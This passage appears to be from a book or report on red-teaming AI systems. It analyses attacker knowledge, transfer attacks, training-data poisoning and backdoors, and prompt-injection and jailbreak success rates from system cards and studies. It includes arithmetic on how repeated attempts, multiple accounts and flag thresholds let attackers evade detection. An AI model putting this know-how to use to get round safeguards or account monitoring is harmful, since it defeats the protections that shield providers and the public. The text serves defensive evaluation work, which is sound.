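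Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm too. They consider it more reasonable to rely on keeping the data secret, because organisations often protect users' data for other reasons. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it, but they warn that preparing for such an attacker may be far too pessimistic. Similar pessimism lowered the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' spam filter by 26 points when nobody attacked.

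A chat service has few secrets that work like a key. A company can change a leaked password in a minute, but if a closed model's weights leak, it has to train another model, which is expensive, and the thief still has the old one. The design of a filter is easier to change than the weights, but it is also easier to give away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the US research institute RAND, describes a similar problem with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. A company that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would want its filter to hold up against Emil.

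### Practising on a similar model

An attacker who cannot get the target's weights may find or train a model that resembles it. He looks for attacks that work on this **substitute model**, which he can inspect fully, and then tries them on the target. An attack that also works on the target is said to transfer. Searching on the substitute uses up none of his attempts against the real system, and the company cannot see it.

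Attacks can transfer because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If a small change to an input pushes two such models towards the same error, the attacker can find the change on one and use it on the other. Researchers disagree about how often this works. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be easier than people had thought, while *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) finds that attacks transfer poorly.

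The attackers behind the 72%, 80% and 93% above had the target's own training data and training method. Alecci and colleagues considered that unrealistic, so they tested eight cases in which the attacker's substitute model either matched or differed from the target in the source of its data, its architecture and the balance of classes in its training set. They collected pictures of cats and dogs, men and women, and bicycles and motorbikes from both Google and Bing, and ran about 13,000 tests of 14 attacks. Mismatches of all three kinds noticeably weakened the attacks. An attacker also cannot tell in advance which case applies unless he already has the target's weights.

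Both findings can be right, because transfer works well for an attacker who can reproduce the target's training and much less well for one who has to guess at it. The developers of closed frontier models publish little about their training data, so most attackers have to guess. But the tests used image classifiers, so they don't measure how much less effective an attack becomes when it moves from one chat model to another.

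### One known part of a larger system

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who knows one part of a real system perfectly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, they attacked Gmail's scanner for malicious attachments. The scanner first does a quick check for the signatures of known malware. File-type detectors then decide what kind of file the attachment is and send it to a specialist scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of these detectors is Magika, a small neural network whose weights Google had published. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for something else may avoid the PDF scanner.

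The researchers first had to find out whether Gmail used the published version. With the company's permission, they sent files through Gmail and saw that it behaved like the published version. A few black-box queries confirmed that they had white-box knowledge of this part.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. With access to its weights, the researchers could make it misjudge 90% of files by changing 5 bytes in each, though this could break the file. When they required the file to keep working, changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate on seven common formats, and with no limit on changes they always succeeded.

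Those rates are for Magika alone. An attack on the whole scanner has to get past every stage, so a 90% success rate against one stage means a rate of *at most* 90% against the whole. For the whole scanner, the researchers report a single demonstration, in which one malicious PDF reached a second account of their own. The PDF also had to get past the signature check and the older file-type rules. The researchers had to send it without its file extension, because Gmail would otherwise have passed it straight to the PDF scanner without running Magika. Some recipients might not open such a file. Full knowledge of one part therefore helped a lot but wasn't enough. Dana would be in the same position, because she can't learn anything about the filter from the weights she stole.

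Nasr and colleagues then tested what Google could gain by keeping Gmail's version secret. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 35% when the attacker changed 10 bytes and had one substitute model. But attackers who trained many substitutes recovered most of that loss. Changing which bytes the network reads also helped until attackers trained enough variants to cover the possibilities. Attackers could also use some test files to work out roughly which bytes Gmail was reading.

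The defence that worked best closely follows Kerckhoffs's principle. It scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key, using one round of a standard encryption method, before the network processes them. The attacker may know everything except the key. Even with 512 substitute models trained under other keys, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put this defence into Gmail. It protects only against attacks prepared on other models, and the researchers say that an attacker who had the weights and key, or who could send the real system a very large number of queries, might still get through. They also doubt that scrambling would work on harder tasks without making the model much less useful. That seems a serious obstacle for a chat model, which has to interpret its input rather than just recognise a file type.

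### What an attacker can change

The most common power is **writing prompts**. An attacker may also have some control over how the model picks its words, for instance through a setting that makes replies more varied. Some developer interfaces also let the customer **start the model's reply**, which the model continues as if it had written the opening itself. Users of an ordinary chat website can't do this, so a test that allows it represents a different attacker from one that doesn't.

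Prompt injection works by **planting text** where an agent will read it. The attacker can't choose what the user asks or when the agent reads the text. But the agent may have access to the user's email or files, which an attacker who writes the prompts himself would not get.

With **fine-tuning through an interface**, a customer uploads examples and the company trains its model further on them. Businesses use this to teach a model their own style or subject, but an attacker can use it to train away the model's refusals.

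An attacker can **poison the training data** before the developer finishes the model, or **change the weights** afterwards. Changing the weights gives the attacker the most power over the model, but it requires a copy of the model or control of the developer's computers.

### Poisoned data

Huang and colleagues describe two early poisoning attacks in which more knowledge made the attacker more efficient. One was on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its user's email. The attacker wanted the filter to block legitimate messages so that the user would switch it off. If he knew only the victim's language, he could send emails containing a whole dictionary, which taught the filter to associate ordinary words with spam. If he knew which words people commonly use in email, a shorter list worked at least as well. If he could guess many of the words in a particular message, such as a competitor's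 bid for a contract, he could get the filter to block that message.

The other attack was on a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. By adding junk traffic while the detector was learning, an attacker could make a later flood of traffic seem normal. An attacker who could see traffic at only one entry point and raised average traffic by 10% increased the share of floods the detector missed from under 4% to 28%. The attacker could also add a little more junk each week for several weeks, so that the detector gradually learned to treat it as normal.

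There is a theoretical limit to how much poisoning a learner can withstand. Papernot and colleagues cite a proof that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε if an attacker can corrupt more than a share

β = ε / (1 + ε)

of the training examples. For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and β is 1/11, or about 9%. This is the worst case. In one experiment they describe, an attacker who relabelled examples at random had to change about 40% of the labels to do serious damage to a simple classifier, and one who chose the examples with care still needed 30%.

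Nobody could plausibly write 9% of the text that a frontier model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues mention an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for one large model. But the formula covers attacks that ruin a model's overall accuracy, and an attacker may have a much narrower goal. He might plant a **backdoor**, a word or phrase that makes the model misbehave only when it appears in a prompt. A backdoor hardly changes the model's average performance, so the limit does not rule one out even if the attacker controls only a tiny share of the data. Vassilev and colleagues report that such attacks may need only a relatively small part of the dataset, and that one backdoor phrase worked as a universal jailbreak.

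They also describe a practical attack on training datasets that are published as lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy a lapsed address on the list and put his own text there. He doesn't need to know anything about the model, which may not exist yet. Villa and colleagues note that he needs only some idea of what data the developer will use.

### Reading weights and changing them

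Carla could both read and change the weights of her copy, but some people can do only one. An auditor may be allowed only to read a model's weights, while a customer who fine-tunes a closed model changes its weights without ever seeing them.

An attacker who can only read a model's weights must still find an input that the unchanged model will mishandle, while one who can change the weights may not need a clever input. A test in which the red team reads the weights but doesn't change them is therefore weak evidence of what a fine-tuning customer could do.

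When Dana strips the refusals from her stolen copy, the company's own service doesn't change. Her copy is enough if she wants dangerous advice, but if she wants to steal from the company's customers, she can only use it for practice. Like Carla, she also has no account to lose. According to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines are harder to monitor than people who use a model through a company's interface.

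### Ranking attackers by their resources

Another way to classify attackers is by their resources. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, examines how developers can prevent model theft and defines five categories of attacker by "operational capacity". According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, these range from opportunistic criminals seeking money to well-funded nation-state operations. The top category includes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The report lists 38 ways of gaining access to the weights and estimates which categories of attacker could carry out each.

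Almost any two attackers can be ranked by their resources, but not always by their knowledge. If a company says its security should stop the third category but not the fifth, everyone will understand that it should stop the second as well. But a red team can't infer from this ranking what an attacker knows when he starts sending prompts. Emil has hardly any money but already knows the filter's design, while a rich criminal gang may have only the model's replies to work from.

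The two classifications can be linked, because an attacker's resources affect how much it can learn about a model. RAND's categories help to estimate which attackers could go from seeing a closed model's replies to obtaining its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so even the weakest attacker can have them. A developer's computer security therefore partly determines which attacker profiles its safeguards must withstand.

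### Combining knowledge and power

The table below shows an attacker for each realistic combination of knowledge and power. "Partial inside information" covers attackers who know more than the model's replies but don't have its weights. Some of these attackers can't be ranked against each other by how much they know.

| | Sees only replies | Has partial inside information | Has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
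| Writes prompts | The subscriber who wants weapons advice | Emil, who knows the filter's design | A fraudster attacking a chat service built on a model he has downloaded |
| Starts the model's reply | A developer whose interface allows it | A developer who also sees word probabilities | Anyone running his own copy |
| Plants text for an agent | The thief who emails a stranger's agent | A supplier who knows how a client's agent screens its email | A spy who practises on a copy of the model behind the agent |
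| Fine-tunes through an interface | A customer who trains away a closed model's refusals | A customer who also knows how the company screens uploaded examples | – |
| Poisons training data | A propagandist who fills the web with pages and hopes that developers collect them | Someone who buys a lapsed web address on a published list of training sources | An employee who can study the current model and add data for the next one |
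| Changes the weights directly | – | – | Carla, who edits her own copy |

Three cells are empty. Nobody can edit weights directly without having them, and a person who has them rarely needs the company's fine-tuning service.

Some attacks require more than one kind of access. Using a backdoor takes two steps: poisoning the training data and, perhaps a year later, getting the trigger phrase into the finished model's input. Different people can carry out these steps. If the trigger is on a web page that an agent reads, neither step requires an account with the company that provides the model.

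## How do repeated attempts change the result?

Surveys of attacks on image classifiers often sort them by "attack frequency". A **one-time attack** calculates its altered picture in a single step. An **iterative attack** improves the picture over many steps, which usually gives a better result but takes more computing and, if the attacker needs the target's responses, more queries. These categories describe the attacker's algorithm, not how often he uses the live system. An attacker with a substitute model can run thousands of steps on it and then submit one picture to the live system.

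For a deployed AI system, it is more useful to treat frequency as the attacker's budget for attempts, counted in queries, hours, money and accounts. Davies measured the effort of jailbreaking in hours and FAR.AI measured it in dollars. These units don't convert neatly into each other, because a patient amateur and a well-funded company are limited by different resources.

Attackers often reach another limit before they run out of money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt with 1,000 tokens of each costs about 5 cents, so 200 attempts cost less than $10. Attacks on an agent that reads long files at every attempt cost far more. The subscriber who wants weapons advice could easily afford 10,000 short prompts, but he may lose his account long before he sends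 them all.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are **independent**, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the result of the next, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An attack that works once in a thousand attempts gives these results:

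| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

At first, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Later attempts add less because the attacker is more likely to have succeeded already. He needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance, which would cost about $33 at the price above. A defence that looks excellent against one attempt can therefore be poor against a thousand, just as a second attempt changed which of its two filters the company should choose.

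The formula assumes that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die, but we usually learn something about the target from an attacker's failures. If somebody has tried 100 times to get into a safe and failed, it is probably a good safe, and his next attempt is less likely to work than we thought before he started.

### Forty coding scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, issued in June, includes a good test of the formula. A system card is a report that a developer issues with a new model, describing how it tested the model. This one covers two versions of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners.

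The security company Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker called Shade, which attempts prompt injections against a coding agent. In the test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Mythos 5, 0.45% of the attempts succeeded, or about 36 out of 8,000. Shade succeeded at least once in 8 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 0.45% chance of success, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 24 scenarios (59%) on average.

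The main reason is probably that the success rate varied widely between scenarios around the 0.45% average. All 36 successes fell in those 8 scenarios, where the rate was about 2.25%. At that rate, 200 attempts are almost certain to include a success. In the other 32 scenarios the rate was presumably close to zero, though 200 failures in each cannot prove that it was exactly zero.

Take a smaller example with two scenarios, one in which every attack works and one in which none does. The attacker breaks exactly half of the scenarios however many attempts he makes, but the average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that two attempts will break 75% of them and that ten will break practically all. The formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, is a concave function of *p*, meaning that its graph bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, its average over several scenarios is therefore at most its value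 at their average *p*. Putting an average rate into the formula can overstate the share of scenarios that will break, but it can't understate it, as long as attempts within each scenario are independent.

Shade's 200 attempts may have been variations of a single idea, which would make them less effective than attempts based on 200 different ideas. The published totals don't show how much of the gap comes from this and how much from uneven scenarios.

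The same gap appears in Anthropic's other tests with Shade. The table includes results for a later model, taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, issued in July. The "computer use" test has 14 scenarios in which the agent works with a screen, as a person would. All the models used extended thinking, in which they reason at length before acting, and none had additional safeguards against prompt injection.

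| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Mythos 5, computer use | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 11 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

All 200 attempts failed in 17 of the 40 scenarios for Opus 4.8, although 7% of coding attempts succeeded overall. If the scenarios were equally vulnerable, 200 failures in a row would be almost impossible. The last row shows a more extreme case, in which about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario with a success rate of about 7.5%. Anthropic would have measured a rate of zero if it had left that scenario out, and 14 times the actual overall rate if it had tested only that scenario.

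Jailbreaks show the same pattern. With 50 replies to each prompt, Chouldechova and colleagues measured a success rate of 83%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been nearly 100%. Some prompts apparently never worked, even with repeated attempts.

### Which rate should a tester report?

Anthropic's results for Shade include two attack success rates. The **attempt-level rate** is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the **scenario-level rate** is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. When every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the scenario-level rate is never lower than the attempt-level rate. It also never falls as attempts are added, so it means little unless the number of attempts allowed is also reported. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts per scenario in its coding tests but 10 in its browser tests, so the scenario-level rates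 for the two are not comparable.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added safeguards against prompt injection to Mythos 5, the attempt-level rate in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The scenario-level rate counts a scenario with one success the same as one in which every attempt works. Anthropic attributes the rise to scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and calculates that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

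A thief who targets an email agent gets only one or two tries against each victim, but he can practise on his own account first. If one of his 200 practice emails works, he will send that one to the victim, and its chance of working again may be much higher than the attempt-level rate of 0.45%. The scenario-level rate measures how often such practice would produce an email to send, but neither rate measures how reliably that email would work afterwards.

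Anthropic describes its test as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know their target system and because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The first reason is convincing for a bank's private agent, whose instructions and tools no outsider has seen, but less convincing for a consumer product, because an attacker can buy the same subscription as the victim.

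An attacker can also repeat an attempt across victims. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the email has a 0.1% chance of working in each inbox, the attacker can expect one victim on average. If the inboxes are independent, the chance of at least one victim is 63%. But everyone receives the same text, and many of their agents may run on the same model, so the email is more likely to fail everywhere or to work in several inboxes at once. The average is still one victim, but a company concerned about the worst case for its customers should worry more about attacks whose results are correlated in this way.

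### One, ten and a hundred attempts

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute developed another test, Agent Red Teaming, for agents that use tools. It uses attacks that worked against several models, drawn from those that thousands of human red-teamers wrote in competitions. Anthropic's June card gives the chance that an attacker finds a successful prompt injection within 1, 10 or 100 attempts, measured over 19 scenarios.

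With one attempt, the chance of a successful attack was 0.1% for Mythos 5, its predecessor Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. With 100 attempts, it was 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6% respectively. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have ranked the three models as equal, although an attacker with 100 attempts was twice as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5. For a rate of exactly 0.1%, the formula for independent attempts predicts 1.0% after 10 attempts and 9.5% after 100. Rounding accounts for most of the difference between that 9.5% and the 4.8% for Mythos 5, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.05% also rounds to 0.1% and leads to 4.9% after 100 attempts.

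By July, Anthropic had retired this test because its models had been close to the best possible score for several releases. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, covers coding, tool use and computer use, and reports results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. These are the September figures, with the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate in the last column:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 |
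|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The formula is fairly accurate here because there are only 15 attempts and the success rates are low. Differences in difficulty between scenarios matter little until the attacker has made enough attempts to break the easy ones. For a weaker model, the error is clear even at 15 attempts. In July, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate after 15 would be 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was still more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%).

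Opus 5's figure for 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. Between the two results, Gray Swan had expanded the test from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and Anthropic had changed how it ran the model. Results from different editions of the test are therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become safer. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average across computer use (4.1%), coding (0.3%) and tool use (0.0%).

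### When another model answers

The September card also repeats the coding test with Shade, and the results look much worse than June's. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 9.70% of attempts and in 31 of 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 did about as badly, at 9.26% and 31 scenarios. In June, attacks on Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts and in 8 scenarios.

The likely explanation is a safeguard that may have an older model, Opus 4.8, answer in Fable's place when Fable's filters detect a request about hacking or biology. The June test excluded this fallback, and the September test included it. Opus 5's rate also rose, from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Claude Sonnet 5's rate stayed at 0.3%, which suggests that the attacks had not become much stronger.

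paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, goes further and claims that every successful attack in the September card was against the fallback model. That is not true of the card as a whole. On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, Anthropic counted five successes, of which four were against Fable 5.1 itself. The claim may be right about the coding test, but then something else must have changed as well. In June, Opus 4.8 gave way in only 7.03% of coding attempts with extended thinking, so it could not have pushed Fable 5 to 9.70% even by answering every time. Without extended thinking its rate was 17.44%, which would be more than enough.

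The fallback makes it harder for a subscriber to get hacking advice, but if the explanation is right, it may also give the thief an agent that is easier to deceive. The fallback made little difference on the benchmark, where the success rate was 0.06% when the fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. Anthropic also has probes that check what an agent reads for planted instructions, and these reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the coding test to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios.

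### Repetition and adaptation

An attacker who makes 200 attempts may resend one prompt in the hope of a different reply, work through a list of old tricks, or change approach based on earlier results. Only the last method is adaptive, and the number of attempts doesn't show which one the attacker used.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared these approaches. This is the June study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in which static disguises almost never worked, and Franco has since added Fable 5.1. The attacker, a freely available language model with its refusals removed, had black-box access to its target. A reply counted as a success for the attacker only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

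The study's attacks can be compared at three levels of effort. The simplest disguised the request in one of six fixed ways. A second method wrote a persuasive version of each request without access to the target's replies. The third searched for a prompt that worked, using the replies to decide which versions to develop.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
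| Persuasion written for each request, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search guided by replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The rows use different units. The first row gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with six fixed-disguise attempts per request and 46,956 against each model. The other rows count each request once, however many prompts the search sent. Even if every fixed-disguise success was on a different request, the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 would cover only 1.0% of requests, and the 17 against Fable 5 only 0.2%. Adaptive search still did far better, so the different units don't explain the gap.

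Trying more old tricks thus gained the attacker very little. Feedback from the target seemed to matter a great deal for Fable 5, where the rate was 0.42% without feedback and 5.02% with it. Against Fable 5.1, however, persuasion without any feedback did almost as well as the search. In that case, the fixed disguises lacked a prompt written for the particular request. An attacker can write one on his own computer without using any attempts.

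The timing of the successes supports the same conclusion. The search had three steps, and just over half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first, when it had little or no feedback to use. Another adaptive method, which could revise a prompt up to 12 times, did no better against Opus 4.8, with a success rate of 7.66%, although it covered only part of the list of requests. These results suggest that an attacker with a good method gets most of its benefit within a few attempts.

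Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model than the one used on the other two targets, which weakens the comparison. Some of the increase in persuasion from 0.42% to 7.63% may come from the newer attacker being more persuasive. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its exact size.

Missing replies complicate the measurement of robustness. Fable 5 returned no reply to 44% of the persuasion and search attempts, against 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the search attempts that did get a reply, the success rates were nearly the same, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Whether the missing replies would still protect Fable 5 against an attacker with more attempts depends on their cause. Repeating a request is useless if it always produces an empty reply. But if empty replies are partly a matter of chance, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get an answer,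 and then the odds of success are about the same as against Opus 4.8.

Success rates varied widely between requests, as they did between the coding scenarios. Across persuasion and search together, 8.19% of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but 45.6% succeeded on requests about psychological manipulation. An attacker interested in that subject would need few attempts.

Anthropic's coding test is harder to classify. Its attacker, Shade, is adaptive in that Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios, but it trained against earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against the new ones. Mythos 5's rate of 0.45% therefore applies to an attacker that had trained on the scenarios and against earlier models, but had not learned from Mythos 5 itself. One model in the June test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had been among Shade's training targets. When it used extended thinking, attacks on it succeeded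 in 12.71% of attempts and in 36 of 40 scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 is older and probably weaker than Mythos 5, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how much training against the target helps, but it gives a reason to think that 0.45% is too low for an attacker that can train against Mythos 5.

### The chance of getting caught

The formula for repeated attempts lets the attacker continue for as long as he likes. On a real service he may lose his account first. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, ends the account with probability *q*, and otherwise changes nothing. Let *S* be the chance that he succeeds before losing the account. He either succeeds at once, or nothing happens and he is back where he started:

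S = p + (1 − p − q)S, which gives S = p / (p + q).

With *p* = 0.1% and *q* = 1%, the attacker's chance of success is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. An account lasts about 91 attempts on average, so the other limits on his budget hardly matter. With ten accounts, he fails only if all ten fail, so his chance of success is 1 − (10/11)¹⁰, or 61%. With 25 accounts, it is just over 90%.

If he also has a limit of *k* attempts on each account, the chance for one account becomes

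[p / (p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᵏ].

This reduces to the earlier formula when *q* is zero. For 200 attempts it gives 8%, compared with 18% if nobody were watching.

The expression p/(p + q) depends only on the ratio of *p* to *q*. Making a model twice as hard to jailbreak therefore helps as much against this attacker as becoming twice as good at noticing him. Either change reduces his chance of success with one account from 9% to just under 5%. Developers may find *q* easier to improve, because a filter has to recognise an attack before the model replies, while a system that closes accounts can look back over hundreds of messages.

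The figure of 61% for ten accounts again assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that half of all forbidden requests can never succeed and the other half succeed with probability 0.2% per attempt. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of success with one account hardly changes, at 8%, but with ten accounts it falls to 42%. A company can lower it further by linking the accounts, for example through a shared payment card, so that an attacker who loses one loses the rest. However, an attacker who learns from each closed account will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

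Detection matters most to attackers who need many attempts. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that defeated the filters of two leading developers with only one bit of feedback per query. The attack took hundreds of thousands of queries, cost a few hundred dollars, and set off many flags. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting an account closed, an attack that needed 500,000 attempts would use up about 500 accounts.

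### What developers do with an account's history

A company can't raise *q* as high as it likes, because filters also flag honest customers. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one honest message in 100,000, and a heavy user sends 10,000 messages a year. By the formula for repeated attempts, that user has a 9.5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once during the year. If a single flag closed an account, the company would ban nearly a tenth of its honest heavy users every year.

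Using the account's history gives a better tradeoff. If the company closes an account at the third flag instead of the first, the honest user's risk falls from 9.5% to about 0.02%. If each of the attacker's attempts has a 1% chance of being flagged, his chance of succeeding before he loses the account rises from 9% to 25%. The two extra flags help him exactly as much as two extra accounts would. The calculation treats flags as independent, so it understates the risk for some honest users, such as a security researcher or toxicologist who may set off the same false alarm every day.

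Developers respond at several levels. Fable's filters act on a single request, passing it to the older model without necessarily doing anything to the account. Anthropic notifies users of its apps when this happens, which is considerate to honest users but also tells attackers that they have set off a filter. OpenAI and Anthropic also suspend or ban customers who break their rules. If a customer is a business with thousands of users, closing its account would cut off all of them because of one person's attack. OpenAI therefore lets such businesses attach an anonymous identifier for each user, so that it can act against a single user.

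A company can judge an account's history only if it keeps a record of it. Customers must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days to use Fable 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A limit of that kind could favour a patient attacker, who might spread his attempts over months so that few suspicious messages are on file at any time. The attack would then take longer, and time is also part of his budget.

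Other measures change the numbers in the formula for every attacker at once. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic combines its filters with threat intelligence, a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report weaknesses) and procedures for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. If the company repairs a weakness after seeing it used on one account, *p* also falls on the attacker's nine other accounts, making them less useful than when he bought them.

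Finally, a developer can make accounts harder to replace. Anthropic checks the identity and purpose of organisations that want the less restricted Mythos models. An attacker who passed these checks by deception would face weaker safeguards, so his *p* would be higher, but if he were banned, he could not quickly get another such account with a new email address. A banned attacker can replace an ordinary account for little more than the price of a new subscription, unless the company can recognise him when he comes back.

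## Is black-box testing enough?

Shade, Franco's search and FAR.AI's toolkit all attacked their targets from the outside. Critics of this kind of testing say evaluators also need to see inside a model, because black-box tests miss failures that a determined attacker may eventually find.

### The case for testing from outside

Black-box testing is realistic because nearly everyone who attacks a hosted model is either a customer, like the subscriber who wants weapons advice, or someone who can get a customer's agent to read their text, like the thief. Neither can read the weights, so a weakness visible only in the weights may be of no use to them.

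Black-box testing also covers the whole system, because a prompt to the live service passes through every part in the configuration the company actually runs. Someone who examined only the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 would not have learned that an older model sometimes answers in its place. Testing a single part can also make a system look weaker than it is, as happened with Gmail's malware scanner.

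Black-box testing requires only the access that a developer already sells, so a tester can run the same attacks on competing products without first persuading each company to share its secrets. If a tester with an ordinary account gets instructions for making a nerve agent, the company can't dismiss the result by saying that real attackers wouldn't have had the same access.

### What these tests have measured

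The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI also compared how long it took to break two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. This is real progress, but the two times aren't fully comparable, because the 10 minutes went on finding and applying an attack that was already public and the 7 hours on inventing a new one. If somebody published the new attack, the next person might need only minutes too. Without a published attack, AISI expects that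 a novice would take far longer than its experts to invent a similar one.

Davies, who leads the red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that his team has built more sophisticated attacks each time developers made progress, so 7 hours in a later test means a stronger defence than 7 hours in an earlier one. AISI also works with developers to fix what it finds, and its testers may know more about a system than a customer would.

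Even a rough measure, such as the time needed to break a model, can show large differences between companies. Davies reported that his team needed about 30 minutes to break some providers' latest models and about 5 hours for others. More capable models are not much better at resisting attacks. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard capability test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

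The later figures are similar. In 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. This result doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving, because the test covered hacking instead of biology and the attackers had more experience. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), when another, unnamed model refused a request, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied.

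FAR.AI measures how much money an attack takes to develop, rather than how much time. Its toolkit, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, breaks known jailbreaks into building blocks and recombines them automatically. The tests used several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attacker could spend $58 to develop a universal attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, or $24 to develop one for hacking alone.

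FAR.AI's toolkit failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got the model to help with cyberattacks. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's cost estimate of more than $14,000 assumes an attacker who makes little effort beyond running the toolkit. FAR.AI warns that an expert who learns from what works could probably find far more jailbreaks.

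### What a tester can't see from outside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the best-known criticism of black-box testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. The researchers accept that black-box tests are useful but argue that these tests alone can't support a rigorous audit.

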